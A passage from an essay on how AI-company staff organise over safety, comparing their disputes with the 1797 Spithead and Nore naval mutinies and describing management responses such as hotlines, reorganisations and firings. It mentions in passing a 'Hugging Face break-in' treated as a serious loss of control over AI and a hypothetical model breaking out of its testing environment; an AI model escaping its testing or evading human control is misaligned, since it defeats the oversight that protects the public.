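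A refusal in Washington gives staff a reason to go back to their employers, but doing so divides them again. Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining until at least January is a partial concession like the one in the example, whether or not Dario Amodei meant it as one. Employees who want pacing can count it as progress, but those who want the company to stop training new models have gained a few weeks and may find it harder to recruit colleagues during that time.

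Outside protesters can also make things awkward for sympathetic staff. In September the marchers urged employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to leave their jobs, while organisers inside the industry were asking worried colleagues to stay.

### Rank and loyalty

Junior and senior staff can agree about a danger and still resent each other. Turner spent months trying to persuade Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to take a stand, because he thought Dean had enormous leverage and that his departure "would be a disaster for the company". Dean had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Dean also signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in 2026. Google signed its contract anyway, and Dean stayed. In the same piece, Turner advises people who signed the pledge to "explain, renounce the pledge, or quit".

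This is Turner's side of the story, and Dean may have argued against the contract in private. But the complaint is natural for junior staff, who have less influence and more to fear. Liguori told the BBC that DeepMind's employees were "scared of retaliation" and felt watched. Google says it has dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation. Managers could exploit the difference in rank without planning to. If they offered to consult senior researchers before signing the next military contract, those researchers would gain a real concession, but junior engineers would have only the researchers' word that they had objected.

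Loyalty to a company discourages cooperation with rivals' staff. In July, signers at Anthropic were agreeing with their chief executive, while signers at Meta were closer to contradicting theirs. Shares also give staff at each company a financial reason to want the other to pause first. If OpenAI pauses and Anthropic does not, for example, Anthropic's shares may rise. People who believe their own company is the most careful have a moral reason to want the same thing. Jacob Coxon thought many of his colleagues at Anthropic were in this position.

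Not all staff put their employer first, though. Google's February signers and Dean backed a competitor even though this could lose Google a contract. Josh Engels, who worked on safety at DeepMind, turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI and joined METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, partly because he thinks outside organisations need to hold the companies to account.

### People who doubt the danger

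Some researchers don't accept that AI is likely to escape human control. The best known is Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025 and has spent years dismissing predictions that AI will wipe out humanity. An employee who agrees with him might still strike for whistleblower protection, but would be unlikely to give up pay to delay a model.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks many employees of frontier AI companies misjudge the danger because of where they work. He calls them "out of touch", especially at Anthropic, and describes "a religious energy" among them. He thinks many of them trust their forecasts too much because they bet on AI early and have repeatedly been right. They expect AI to improve itself faster and faster. Lambert instead expects what he calls lossy self-improvement, in which models become superhuman at mathematics and programming but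 still lack intuition and creativity, and people still have to decide how to use limited computing power.

His remarks about the companies' culture are based on his own encounters and those of friends who work elsewhere. One reader objected that the Hugging Face break-in had already involved a serious loss of control without any self-improvement. But Lambert also believes the companies don't watch their models closely enough. He and Coxon could probably support the same demand for better monitoring, but they would disagree about what to do next.

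Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, is more suspicious. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she argues that executives market faulty systems as superintelligent and lobby to regulate themselves so that they won't be liable under existing laws. She calls this "regulatory capture", an industry's control of the rules meant to restrain it. Someone who agrees with her would want prosecutors to enforce the law against AI companies, and might see the July letter, which chief executives endorsed, as part of the problem.

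The size of each camp is uncertain. Neither the July letter nor the union vote at DeepMind measured the opinion of all staff, and Lambert is guessing when he says that a substantial group, perhaps not a majority, shares Coxon's views. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. But the respondents were researchers who had published at leading conferences, many of them at universities, and they answered well before the events of 2026.

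Organisers could run their own anonymous poll. The most useful question would be what each person would settle for. The answers would show where the group is likely to split, which would be as useful to management as to the organisers.

### Would a radical flank help?

Division doesn't always weaken a movement. Abdalla (2025) argues in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide* that tech workers' activism is too moderate and would achieve more with a radical flank.

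Abdalla first searched American newspapers for stories about workers at Google and Microsoft, which produced 11,859 articles. Two readers picked out 1,201 by their titles, read those in full and kept 154. These described 153 actions between the late 1980s and March 2025. Anonymous leaks made up 22%, quiet internal protests such as petitions another 22%, and lawsuits 16%. The most common motive was pay, benefits and employment status, at 28%. Opposition to war and support for Palestinians together accounted for 14%. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s, but newspapers choose what to print, so activism itself may not have fallen since. Abdalla thinks later campaigns have won less because companies retaliate more and write contracts that they can't cancel under pressure from staff.

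Abdalla then asked current and former employees who had taken part in such actions to judge 37 tactics. They saw the tactics in sets of four and chose the ones with the most and least impact. A tactic's impact score is the share of its appearances in which people chose it as the most effective minus the share in which they chose it as the least. They judged risk in the same way. Tactics they considered riskier also tended to score higher for impact, with a correlation of 0.58. Violence scored highest on both measures, and strikes and disruptive workplace protests scored highest among the protests.

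Only five people completed all 74 sets. Their rankings were consistent, but they reflect a few activists' beliefs about tactics and don't measure what the tactics achieved. The scores for violence are especially weak evidence.

He argues for a radical flank on the grounds that managers who face radicals become keener to deal with moderates. He cites the argument that Martin Luther King could present himself as the alternative to Malcolm X. He says a flank needn't be violent, but he refuses to rule out violence or the destruction of property. He also advises moderates not to criticise radicals too readily.

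Some research suggests that radical groups can help moderate ones. The sociologist Herbert Haines found in 1984 that moderate civil rights organisations had received more money from outsiders as radical groups became prominent. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg reported experiments on 2,772 American adults, who supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics. Radical goals did not have this effect, which weakens the case that the November protesters will help moderate staff, because the protesters had a radical goal but used ordinary methods.

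Other studies found harms from violent flanks. Research by Tompkins, which Abdalla cites, links them to more repression, though not always to failure. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that the presence of armed groups alongside them made no clear overall difference to success but was associated with lower participation. In a 2020 study of the same civil rights era as Abdalla's example, Omar Wasow estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968, enough to decide the presidential election.

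These studies concern voters, donors and governments. Employers can punish people more selectively than governments can, or choose to be less selective. After the 2024 sit-ins at Google, some of the dismissed workers said many of the others had never entered the occupied offices, while Google insisted that everyone it fired had been directly involved. If the workers are right, moderate colleagues lost their jobs because of a disruptive protest.

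Even a successful radical flank may get little for itself. In the example of 100 researchers, the 40 who want audits make whistleblower protection look modest by comparison, so management grants it sooner than it would have if the 60 had asked alone. The 60 then go back to work, while the 40 still have no audits.

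## The British naval mutinies of 1797 as a comparison

In the spring of 1797, while Britain was at war with revolutionary France, sailors at two anchorages refused orders within a month of each other. The crews at Spithead, off Portsmouth, won higher pay and a royal pardon. The crews at the Nore, in the Thames estuary, asked for further concessions and got none, and the navy hanged more than two dozen men. Coats and MacDougall, in *The Naval Mutinies of 1797*, count more than 100 ships involved in the unrest, across at least five home anchorages. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of these mutinies with the disputes at AI companies, so no historian has tested the parallels drawn below.

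### Spithead: petitions, refusal and a settlement

Sailors' basic pay had not risen for about 140 years (historians date the last rise to 1652, 1653 or 1658), although prices had climbed steeply in the 1790s. Wages often arrived late, and many sailors' families lived on poor relief, according to The Independent's *Echoes of a historic mutiny*. The pursers, who ran the ships' stores, issued 14 ounces of food for every pound and kept the other two. The government had also raised soldiers' pay. Callum Easton's thesis, *A Social and Economic History of the 1797 Fleet Mutinies at Spithead*, calculates what the frozen wages could buy and concludes that lost purchasing power was only one cause of the mutinies. Easton thinks hurt pride mattered at least as much, because the sailors saw others getting what they had been refused.

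In February and March, crews sent unsigned petitions to Lord Howe, a popular admiral who formally commanded the Channel Fleet but was ill at Bath. The petitions were so alike that he suspected a single troublemaker. By 30 March, petitions from 11 ships had reached Lord Bridport, who commanded the fleet at sea (Pfaff, Hechter and Corcoran, 2016, *The Problem of Solidarity in Insurgent Collective Action*). Bridport warned the Admiralty, the board that ran the navy, that a mutiny was coming, but the Admiralty told him to put to sea.

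On 16 April, Easter Sunday, the crews of 16 ships of the line, the navy's largest warships, refused to sail. Each crew elected two delegates, and the 32 delegates met in the admiral's cabin on the *Queen Charlotte*. The mutineers kept up the usual routine and discipline, left most officers on board and let escorts leave with merchant convoys. They promised to end the protest and sail at once if the French fleet left port, which made it harder for ministers to call them traitors.

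The delegates wanted a shilling a day for an able seaman, food weighed at a full 16 ounces to the pound, better care for the sick, continued pay for the wounded, and some shore leave. They did not ask the navy to stop flogging sailors or forcing men into service (impressment).

The Admiralty's board travelled to Portsmouth and made an offer within two days, which the delegates rejected as too low. The board then agreed to the shilling, but the delegates refused to go back to work until Parliament had passed an Act granting the money and the king had pardoned them.

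They had good reason to want both. In 1794 the crew of the *Culloden* refused to sail in a ship they thought unsafe, then gave in because they expected lenient treatment. A court martial sentenced eight of them to hang, according to a Victorian magazine article on Dickens Journals Online. On 21 April 1797 Vice-Admiral Alan Gardner lost his temper with the Spithead delegates, seized one of them and threatened to hang them all. King George III signed a pardon the next day, and most crews returned to duty after hearing it read.

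Parliament then took two weeks to deal with the money, and the crews began to suspect a trick. They also learned of an Admiralty order telling captains to put down any new mutiny by force. On 7 May they refused to sail again. On the *London*, Vice-Admiral John Colpoys ordered his men to fire on sailors, and several people died. The crew nearly hanged the lieutenant who had shot one of them, but they spared him. Across the fleet, crews put about 100 unpopular officers ashore.

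Parliament passed the pay Act in a day, on 9 May, and the government sent Howe, now 71, to Portsmouth with the news and the power to grant a second pardon. He spent several days going from ship to ship. Coats and MacDougall find it ironic that the man who had misjudged the petitions now accepted that the sailors were in the right and did much to settle the dispute. The hardest question was what to do about the officers ashore. Howe agreed that dozens of them would not return, and both sides kept this unwritten agreement, according to American Heritage. He and the delegates celebrated the settlement on 15 May, and the fleet sailed two days later.

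Every crew at Spithead stayed in the mutiny all month. But the settlement did not protect everyone who had mutinied elsewhere. Lee-Jane Giles, a historian of the marines, writes that the parallel mutiny at Plymouth eventually led to the execution of 13 men.

### The Nore: wider demands and a government that refused

Sailors at the Nore sent men to Spithead to find out what was happening, and formed a committee on the *Sandwich* on 6 May. On 12 May, three days before Howe finished his work, the crew took over the ship, and crews on nearby ships did the same. Pfaff and his co-authors count 33 ships that took part, with an average crew of 245, or about 8,100 men in total.

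The delegates elected Richard Parker as their president. He was 30 and better educated than most sailors. He had lost his rank after a court martial in 1793 and had rejoined the navy only in 1797. He later said the delegates had chosen him without his knowledge. He had less power than his title implies, because each ship had its own committee.

On 20 May the delegates gave Admiral Charles Buckner a list of demands. They wanted everything the Spithead crews had won, and also:

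- more shore leave and prompter pay;
- a say in removing abusive or incompetent officers;
- an advance of wages for pressed men, and clemency for deserters;
- juries at courts martial;
- a fairer division of prize money, the proceeds of captured ships.

Some accounts add that the mutineers told the king to dissolve Parliament and make peace with France. That demand was not in the list of 20 May, and if they made it, they did so later.

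The government would not bargain. It offered a pardon and the Spithead terms to crews that returned to duty immediately, and began isolating the rest. Officials stopped all letters to the ships except those urging surrender, and later cut off food and water. An Act of 6 June made it a capital crime to communicate with the mutineers. The Admiralty placed guns on the shore and removed the buoys that marked the safe channels, so the ships could not easily escape to sea.

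The mutineers had meanwhile begun to blockade the Thames and held up more than 100 merchant ships. This caused alarm in London but gained them nothing. On 5 June Parker ordered his men to let merchant ships through, saying it would make a good impression ashore.

The *Clyde* was the first ship to desert, on 29 May, after its captain read the king's pardon to the crew and they answered with three cheers. The *San Fiorenzo* soon followed. The next day, crews from Admiral Adam Duncan's North Sea squadron mutinied, and about a dozen of his ships joined the mutiny at the Nore. Supporters of the mutiny fired on ships that tried to leave. At the trials, witnesses said some men had talked of sailing to France or Ireland, but few had wanted to go. The delegates gave up on 15 June.

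Officers named hundreds of men as ringleaders, and the navy had tried 106 by October. Parker was among the first tried, and the navy hanged him from the yardarm of the *Sandwich* on 30 June. Frykman (2013), in *Connections between Mutinies in European Navies*, gives at least 26 executions, while Johnston (2020), in *Justified in their Actions*, a review of historians' work on the mutinies, gives both "nearly thirty" and "over thirty". After Duncan's fleet, whose crews included many former mutineers, beat the Dutch at Camperdown on 11 October, the Crown pardoned the men still awaiting trial.

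Frykman calls the punishments a reign of terror, while Easton, in a thesis, calls them pragmatic and conciliatory. The two writers are looking at different groups. Most of the 8,100 men went unpunished, but those who came to trial had perhaps a one in four chance of hanging.

### Why Spithead won and the Nore lost

The usual explanation is that the Nore mutineers asked for too much. Royal Museums Greenwich calls their mutiny potentially more serious because they tried to go further. Juries at courts martial would have weakened the officers' authority in a way that a pay rise did not, but most of the other demands were about leave, money and bad officers, as they had been at Spithead. Easton (2025), in *The 1797 Naval Mutinies and Popular Protest in Britain*, treats both mutinies as negotiations that began much alike. Easton argues that they diverged because ministers talked to the fleet at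 Spithead but refused to talk to the one at the Nore, which pushed the Nore's leaders to escalate. This fits the blockade and the threats of June, but it can't explain the list of demands of 20 May, which the delegates wrote before they knew how the government would respond.

Historians also disagree about how political the sailors were. Frykman points to the elected committees, the president and the red flag, and sees the mutinies as part of a revolutionary movement that crossed national borders. The historian James Davey similarly says in Aspects of History's *James Davey on Tempest* that sailors read, discussed politics and knew their rights. Pfaff and his co-authors note, however, that the courts martial searched eagerly for a radical conspiracy and found none, and that the delegates at the Nore saluted the king's birthday and banned contact with "Jacobins or Traitors". Johnston thinks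 grievances were the main cause. The sailors could easily have used revolutionary language to complain about pay. Ministers' fear of a revolution affected the outcome more than the sailors' actual politics did, because it made ministers less willing to compromise.

Public opinion probably made less difference than it seems. The Spithead delegates were good at winning public sympathy, and the Nore mutineers lost much of it because of their blockade. But the government had already refused to negotiate with them before the blockade began.

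Ministers had just given way at Spithead, and that probably mattered more. If they had paid again within a fortnight, every other crew would have had a reason to mutiny. Ministers also had the Channel Fleet back at sea from 17 May, although they still badly needed Duncan's ships. With most of his squadron at the Nore, Duncan kept the Dutch in port by having his few remaining ships signal to an imaginary fleet over the horizon.

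The Nore mutineers were also less united than those at Spithead. Johnston cites Richard Woodman, who argues that the ships at Spithead belonged to one fleet whose crews had time to organise, while those at the Nore were passing through or came from different commands. On about half a dozen of the Nore ships, the mutineers had so little support that they relied on the *Sandwich*'s guns to make the crew join.

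Pfaff and his co-authors tested what held the Nore together, using the logbooks and crew lists of all 33 ships. For each day of the mutiny, they estimated how likely a ship was to leave it:

- Crews that had heard the pardon read were 2.8 times as likely to leave as crews that had not.
- Each ship that had already left raised the others' risk by about 17%.
- Ships with more committed activists held out longer, though this result is less certain.
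- Ships with more Irish sailors left sooner, which is awkward for the theory that Irish rebels kept the mutiny going.

Whether the sailors had served together before made no measurable difference.

The leaders understood the danger of the pardon, so they hid the Spithead terms from some crews and told others that the settlement was a fraud. The 2.8 may be too high, because captains may have read the pardon where they expected a good reception, although the researchers saw no such pattern in the dates. The sample is also small, at 33 ships. But the result makes sense, because a sailor who thought he would hang whatever he did had reason to hold out for victory, and he lost that reason once he believed in the pardon. *Insurgency and Solidarity* (Pfaff and Hechter, 2020) extends the same explanation to Spithead.

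With only two mutinies, we can't separate these causes properly. I think the Nore mutiny failed mainly because the government had already conceded the Spithead terms and the Nore crews were less united. The wider demands made both problems worse, because they gave moderate crews less reason to stay once they could have the Spithead terms without continuing the mutiny.

### A check: Invergordon, 1931

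The navy had another large mutiny over pay in September 1931. During the Great Depression, the government cut naval pay by 10% for most men but by about 25% for junior sailors who had joined before 1925. Many in the Atlantic Fleet learned of the cuts from newspapers as they arrived at Invergordon in Scotland. On 15 September about 1,000 of them refused to take the ships out on exercises. They declared themselves loyal subjects of the king and continued essential work on board.

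News of the mutiny frightened investors, who were already selling the pound, and Britain left the gold standard on 21 September. By then the Admiralty had sent the ships to their home ports and promised to look into cases of hardship. The government soon limited the cuts to 10%.

In 1931 the First Lord of the Admiralty told the House of Commons that the past was past, but the sailors had no written pardon. Over the following months, the navy discharged about 400 men, including Len Wincott, one of the organisers.

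| | Spithead, 1797 | The Nore, 1797 | Invergordon, 1931 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 16 April to 15 May, with a break | 12 May to 15 June | 15 to 16 September |
| Scale | 16 ships of the line | 33 ships | About 1,000 sailors |
| Demands | Pay, food, care of the sick, removal of harsh officers | The Spithead terms, and also juries, leave and prize money | No pay cut, or a smaller one |
| First response | A pay offer within days | A pardon for immediate surrender | Ships sent home; a review of hardship |
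| Result | Pay rise by Act of Parliament | Nothing beyond the Spithead terms | The largest cuts reduced to 10% |
| Punishment | None under the royal pardon | About 26 to 30 hanged | About 400 discharged |

Invergordon fits the theory that narrow demands succeed, but it fits the other theories equally well, because the government had not recently given in to another fleet and was desperate to end the affair quickly. It also shows that a settlement can leave participants unprotected, since many of the men lost their careers even though they had won most of what they asked for.

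### What AI staff have in common with the sailors

Sailors in 1797, like staff at AI companies now, had skills that their employers needed. A warship could not sail without men who knew the rigging, and the most experienced men led the mutiny at the Nore. Petty officers made up 12% of the crews but 32% of those the navy charged as ringleaders. The captain of the *Standard* admitted that the active mutineers "were amongst the best of the ship's company". A research strike would similarly depend on the people who are hardest to replace.

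The sailors began with petitions and refused orders when nobody answered. Google's staff have taken the first step, and the company signed its Pentagon contract within days of their April letter. The Admiralty mistook a petition that was an early warning from most of the fleet for the work of a few agitators. A manager who gets a letter with few signatures could easily make the same mistake, since people who agree may be waiting for others to sign.

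Like the sailors, AI staff also say they support the purpose of the organisation they are defying. Most of the July signers want AI to succeed. The Spithead crews promised to sail if the French came out. Staff planning a stoppage could similarly name in advance the work they would continue, such as fixing security holes, and promise to return at once if a model broke out of its testing environment. They would lose little leverage, and managers would find it hard to say that the strikers were putting the public at risk.

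The Spithead delegates were also right to insist that the terms be put into law. Google's promise in October not to enforce its ban on criticism is closer to what the Invergordon sailors got, because existing contracts still contain the clause. Staff who settle a dispute would be wise to ask for two documents, one changing the policy and one protecting everyone who took part.

The closest parallel is that a settlement with one group can isolate another, as when the 60 researchers go back to work once they have whistleblower protection. After settling with the mutineers at Spithead, the government could tell those at the Nore that it had already been generous, and most of the public agreed. Staff at one AI company could be isolated in the same way if they presented a longer list of demands a month after staff at another had settled.

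The moderates had reason to settle, since the Spithead crews got what they had asked for and holding out for the Nore's demands might have lost them everything. But they had the most influence just before they accepted, and they could have used some of it to ask for a pardon and talks for any other crew that had mutinied by then. AI staff who are close to an agreement could ask their company to extend it to colleagues in other offices, or to keep discussing the demands it has not met.

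### Where the comparison breaks down

The sailors could not legally resign, even if they had volunteered, and the crew lists mark only about a tenth of the men at the Nore as conscripts. Some deserted instead, an average of about 7% of each crew in the year before the mutiny. AI researchers can resign or threaten to.

But because researchers can leave, it is also harder for them to stay united. At the Nore, the leaders made each man swear an oath of loyalty in front of witnesses. After that he had committed a capital crime, and his safest course seemed to be to stay until the whole fleet won a pardon. Researchers on strike can go back to work any morning and expect a welcome. A strike at an AI company should therefore lose people faster than the Nore mutiny did, unless the strikers care a good deal about the cause or about what their colleagues think of them.

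The leaders of the Nore mutiny hid an offer from their fellow sailors. Organisers at an AI company couldn't do the same, because management could email the offer to everyone. Trying would also be foolish, because a researcher who found out would have little reason to trust the organisers about anything else.

The sailors worked for the state, which was at war and could pass an Act against them, stop their letters and hang them. An AI company can sue or dismiss its staff, within legal limits. According to Frykman, Pitt's ministers and leading merchants announced during the mutinies that no seaman without a certificate of good conduct would work in any British maritime industry. American AI companies that jointly refused to hire dissenters would risk an antitrust case. The difference between the sailors' position and that of AI staff is smaller for those who work on military systems, because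 a government that depends on those systems might intervene.

The threat from outside is also different. The French fleet was either in port or at sea, so everyone would have known when the Spithead crews had to keep their promise. A rival AI company is always training its next model, so executives can say on any day that this is the wrong time to stop.

Most of the sailors' demands were for themselves. They could easily tell whether they had received an extra shilling, so Howe was able to settle the dispute in a few days. Many AI staff are acting on behalf of other people, such as civilians in a war or the public at large. They might win more sympathy this way than by asking for higher pay, since they are already rich by most people's standards. But it is much harder to tell when an employer has met such a demand, since nobody can say how much testing would make a model safe enough. An employer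 can also reply that these matters are for governments to decide, but the Admiralty could not say that about its own sailors' food.

Sailors had only a weak counterpart to a researcher's shares. They received a portion of the prize money when their ship captured another, and they gave up that chance while a mutiny kept the ship at anchor. But the officers took most of the money, and an ordinary seaman could serve for years without receiving much. A mutiny therefore cost him little income, whereas a researcher with shares has a good deal to lose.

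## How management responds

AI companies have responded to staff dissent over safety by endorsing what staff asked for, consulting them, making concessions, sending complaints to internal channels, restricting discussion, reorganising teams, refusing to bargain and dismissing people. These responses are listed roughly from least to most severe for staff. The order may not match how far the company meets their demands, since it can endorse a petition and change nothing, or fire the petitioners and later do what they wanted.

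### Endorsing the July letter

Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the July letter by the day after it appeared. Anthropic said that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed, and that its research on self-improving AI showed the need for tools to pace development. OpenAI was more guarded, saying that the world might have to slow development "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the American government. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces both statements.

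In September, in the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation, Sam Altman told all of OpenAI's staff that the company could pace its development, perhaps together with rivals, but that some rivals might not agree, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). The Irish Times version, citing two people who attended, adds that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were recognised safety standards. The Business Times attributes almost the same hope to a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman may have been repeating him, or one report may have confused the two men. OpenAI declined to comment, so outsiders have no confirmed wording to hold Altman to.

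Perhaps the leaders simply agreed with their staff. Altman had publicly rejected the 2023 letter calling for a pause, according to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026), so his change of position was public. On 4 June, almost eight weeks before the staff letter, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. OpenAI also gave up development time. CNA's *Altman tells staff OpenAI is open to slowing AI development* reported that it paused much of its model development for two weeks in August to strengthen its defences, though it did so because of the Hugging Face break-in, not the letter.

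The companies may instead have accommodated the protest without giving anything up. The letter contained no demands of them, and OpenAI helped word it. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it was a bad time for a dispute with their own researchers. Altman's offer depended on his rivals. If every chief executive promises to slow down once the others do, they can all continue at full speed without breaking their promises.

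The evidence is consistent with the leaders both believing in this letter and finding it convenient. They probably did agree with it, because it asked for something they already wanted, so their endorsement is a poor guide to how they treat demands they dislike. A better guide is Google's reaction to the April letter against classified work, since the company signed the contract within days.

### Consulting staff and giving way

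Alex Turner says Google let him put his proposal on the Pentagon contract to senior staff but never answered it. Google had conceded much more to its employees in 2019, after it announced in March that an outside council of eight people would advise it on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Nine days after the announcement, Google abolished the whole council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment". OpenAI gave way about as quickly over its exit agreements in 2024, also under heavy publicity.

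### Sending complaints inside and restricting discussion

When the "Right to Warn" letter appeared in June 2024, OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and that "rigorous debate is crucial". It had also created a hotline for staff to raise concerns anonymously, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024). The hotline fell short of the independent process the signers had asked for.

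Platformer complained that the letter contained few specific allegations. An employee can give a hotline details that would be dangerous or unlawful to publish in a letter. But the company runs the hotline, so a complaint about its leaders may reach those leaders.

Google went further in August 2024, after a federal judge ruled that it had an illegal monopoly in online search. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, emailed employees the same day and asked them to "refrain from commenting on this case" (Fang, 2024, *October 30, 2024*). Google told reporters it only meant that employees should not speak for the company about a lawsuit without approval. Most companies' lawyers would give similar advice. The Alphabet Workers Union, which represents some of Google's American staff, noted that the email also covered internal comments, and that the court might break up the company and put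 their jobs at risk.

The union filed a charge with the NLRB. NLRB's *Google* (2024), which appears to be the docket for that charge, shows a settlement on 24 March 2025. Alphabet Workers Union's *Union Victory Against Google's Antitrust Gag Order* (2025) says the agreement protects every Google worker's right to speak about the case. Because the two sides settled, no judge decided whether the email had been unlawful.

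### Reorganisations and disputed departures

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then closed the team and moved its members into other research groups. The company said this would integrate safety more deeply into its research. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, reported that the team never received its promised share.

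Platformer recognised a pattern from Meta, Google and Twitter. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards and slowly loses interest in their work. When the staff speak out, it dissolves the team and says that safety is now everyone's responsibility. OpenAI's case is less clear, because the team's leaders left before the company closed it. Moving safety staff onto engineering teams can also be sensible, since it may help them find problems earlier. A fairer test is whether anyone afterwards has the staff, computing power and authority that the old team had.

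Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who together led Google's AI ethics team, both left the company in disputed circumstances. In late 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google did not meet her conditions she would agree on a date to leave. She also sent an angry email to an internal group for women and their allies. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately because parts of that email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

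Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and that its authors had given the internal reviewers one day instead of two weeks. Gebru's supporters at Google replied that nearly half of all papers were submitted with a day's notice or less. If they were right, managers had applied a rule to her that they often ignored for others. Almost 2,700 Google employees signed a protest. Sundar Pichai apologised that her departure had led some staff to question their place at Google, and promised a review.

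Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021. It said she had copied confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had been using a program to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Both accounts may be accurate, but they don't establish whether Google would have fired someone else for the same copying. That day Google also told staff it had finished reviewing Gebru's exit and would change how it handled some departures, but it did not publish the findings. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on either exit.

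The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president who led its product policy team, in January on the ground that she had discriminated against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". She had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT have sexual conversations with adults, partly because she doubted that OpenAI could keep teenagers out of them. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. There is no public finding on whether she discriminated against the colleague or on why the company dismissed her.

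### Refusing to bargain

Google was not yet legally required to recognise DeepMind's unions when it declined to do so in May 2026. An American dispute shows that an employer can hold out long after workers have voted. Writers and design analysts who work on Google's products through a contractor, Accenture Flex, chose the Alphabet Workers Union, and an NLRB official certified the result in 2023. According to the NLRB's decision, Google admitted that it had refused to bargain but argued that it had no duty to do so because it was not the workers' joint employer.

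The Board ruled on 8 April 2026 that the refusal was illegal and that both companies must bargain. In The Stand's *NLRB affirms Google’s obligation to bargain* (2026), the union's side described the ruling as a victory for contract workers across the industry who want a say in their conditions. But Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026) says the ruling also lets Google contest the election in court. American employers can't appeal a union's certification directly, so an employer that wants to contest one usually refuses to bargain, loses at the Board and appeals that ruling. More than two years after the certification, the workers were still waiting to learn whether Google had to bargain with them.

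### Firing the Project Nimbus protesters

On 16 April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to protest the company's Nimbus contract with Israel. They stayed for about ten hours, and police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day. Its head of security, Chris Rackow, wrote to all staff that "behaviour like this has no place in our workplace", according to TRT World's *Google fires dozens of employees for protesting its ties with Israel*.

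Google then fired more workers, but the number is uncertain. The usual figure of about 50 comes from the protesters, and HR NEWS notes that Google confirmed further firings but not a total. Claims Journal (2024) reports that the workers' complaint covered about 50 people whom Google had fired or put on leave, so some of them may not have lost their jobs.

Google said it acted because employees had occupied work spaces and made colleagues feel threatened, HR Dive reported. The workers told the NLRB that Google had punished "participation (or perceived participation)" in a peaceful protest tied to their working conditions, according to National Review. The word "perceived" reflects the dispute over who had been in the occupied offices.

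The outcome of their complaint is hard to establish. A case filed against Google in New York on 29 April 2024 matches it in date, place and allegation, though the public record doesn't mention Nimbus. One copy of the docket, NLRB's *Google, LLC* (2024), lists the case as open and shows only the original charge. HR Dive also reported it as open in September 2025, but in May 2026 NLRB's *Recent Charges and Petitions Filings* listed it as closed, with no reason. The case most likely ended between those dates, either because the agency dismissed it or because the workers withdrew it or settled. There is no published finding for either side.

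Some of the dismissed workers also sued. In September 2025 Judge Beth Labson Freeman let them pursue a claim under Title VII, the federal law against workplace discrimination, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Must Defend Pro-Palestinian Workers’ Retaliation Claim* (2025). She thought more facts were needed to decide that claim, and she dismissed at least some of their state-law claims.

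A similar case went against the staff. On 30 August 2026 the NLRB's Division of Advice concluded that Microsoft had lawfully fired two employees who organised a protest over Gaza at its headquarters in 2024. The company had repeatedly asked them to move the event elsewhere before it fired them. Decker (2026), in *September 4, 2026*, identifies the company as Microsoft. The employees had argued that the contract with Israel could damage Microsoft's reputation, and so its profits and their pay. According to The National Law Review's *NLRB Division of Advice*, the division thought this link too remote because the protest was meant to change the company's dealings with Israel, not working conditions. The conclusion is advice from the agency's lawyers, not a ruling by the Board, and a lawyer quoted in McCarter's *New NLRB memo shows limited labor protections for political protest* thinks a Board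 under another president might disagree.

These disputes often end without a ruling. In 2019 Google fired Laurence Berland and Kathryn Spiers, who had criticised its contracts and its hiring of an anti-union consultancy. It said they had broken data security rules. Prosecutors at the US National Labor Relations Board alleged that Google had spied on organisers and fired the two illegally (Abril, 2020, *Google illegally fired two activist employees, federal labor board alleges*). Google settled with six current and former employees in 2022, before the judge ruled (Reuters, 2022, *Google settles over firing of workers protesting immigration cloud deal*).

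SpaceX fired eight engineers over an open letter they had circulated in 2022. The National Labor Relations Board issued a complaint in 2024 but dropped it in February 2026, after another agency decided that SpaceX came under the law for railways and airlines. That law has no equivalent protection for staff who act together, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Labor board gives up oversight of SpaceX in victory for Musk* (2026). SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, so its lawyers might argue that the same law covers AI researchers, though nobody has tested whether that would succeed.

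### What managers can reasonably worry about

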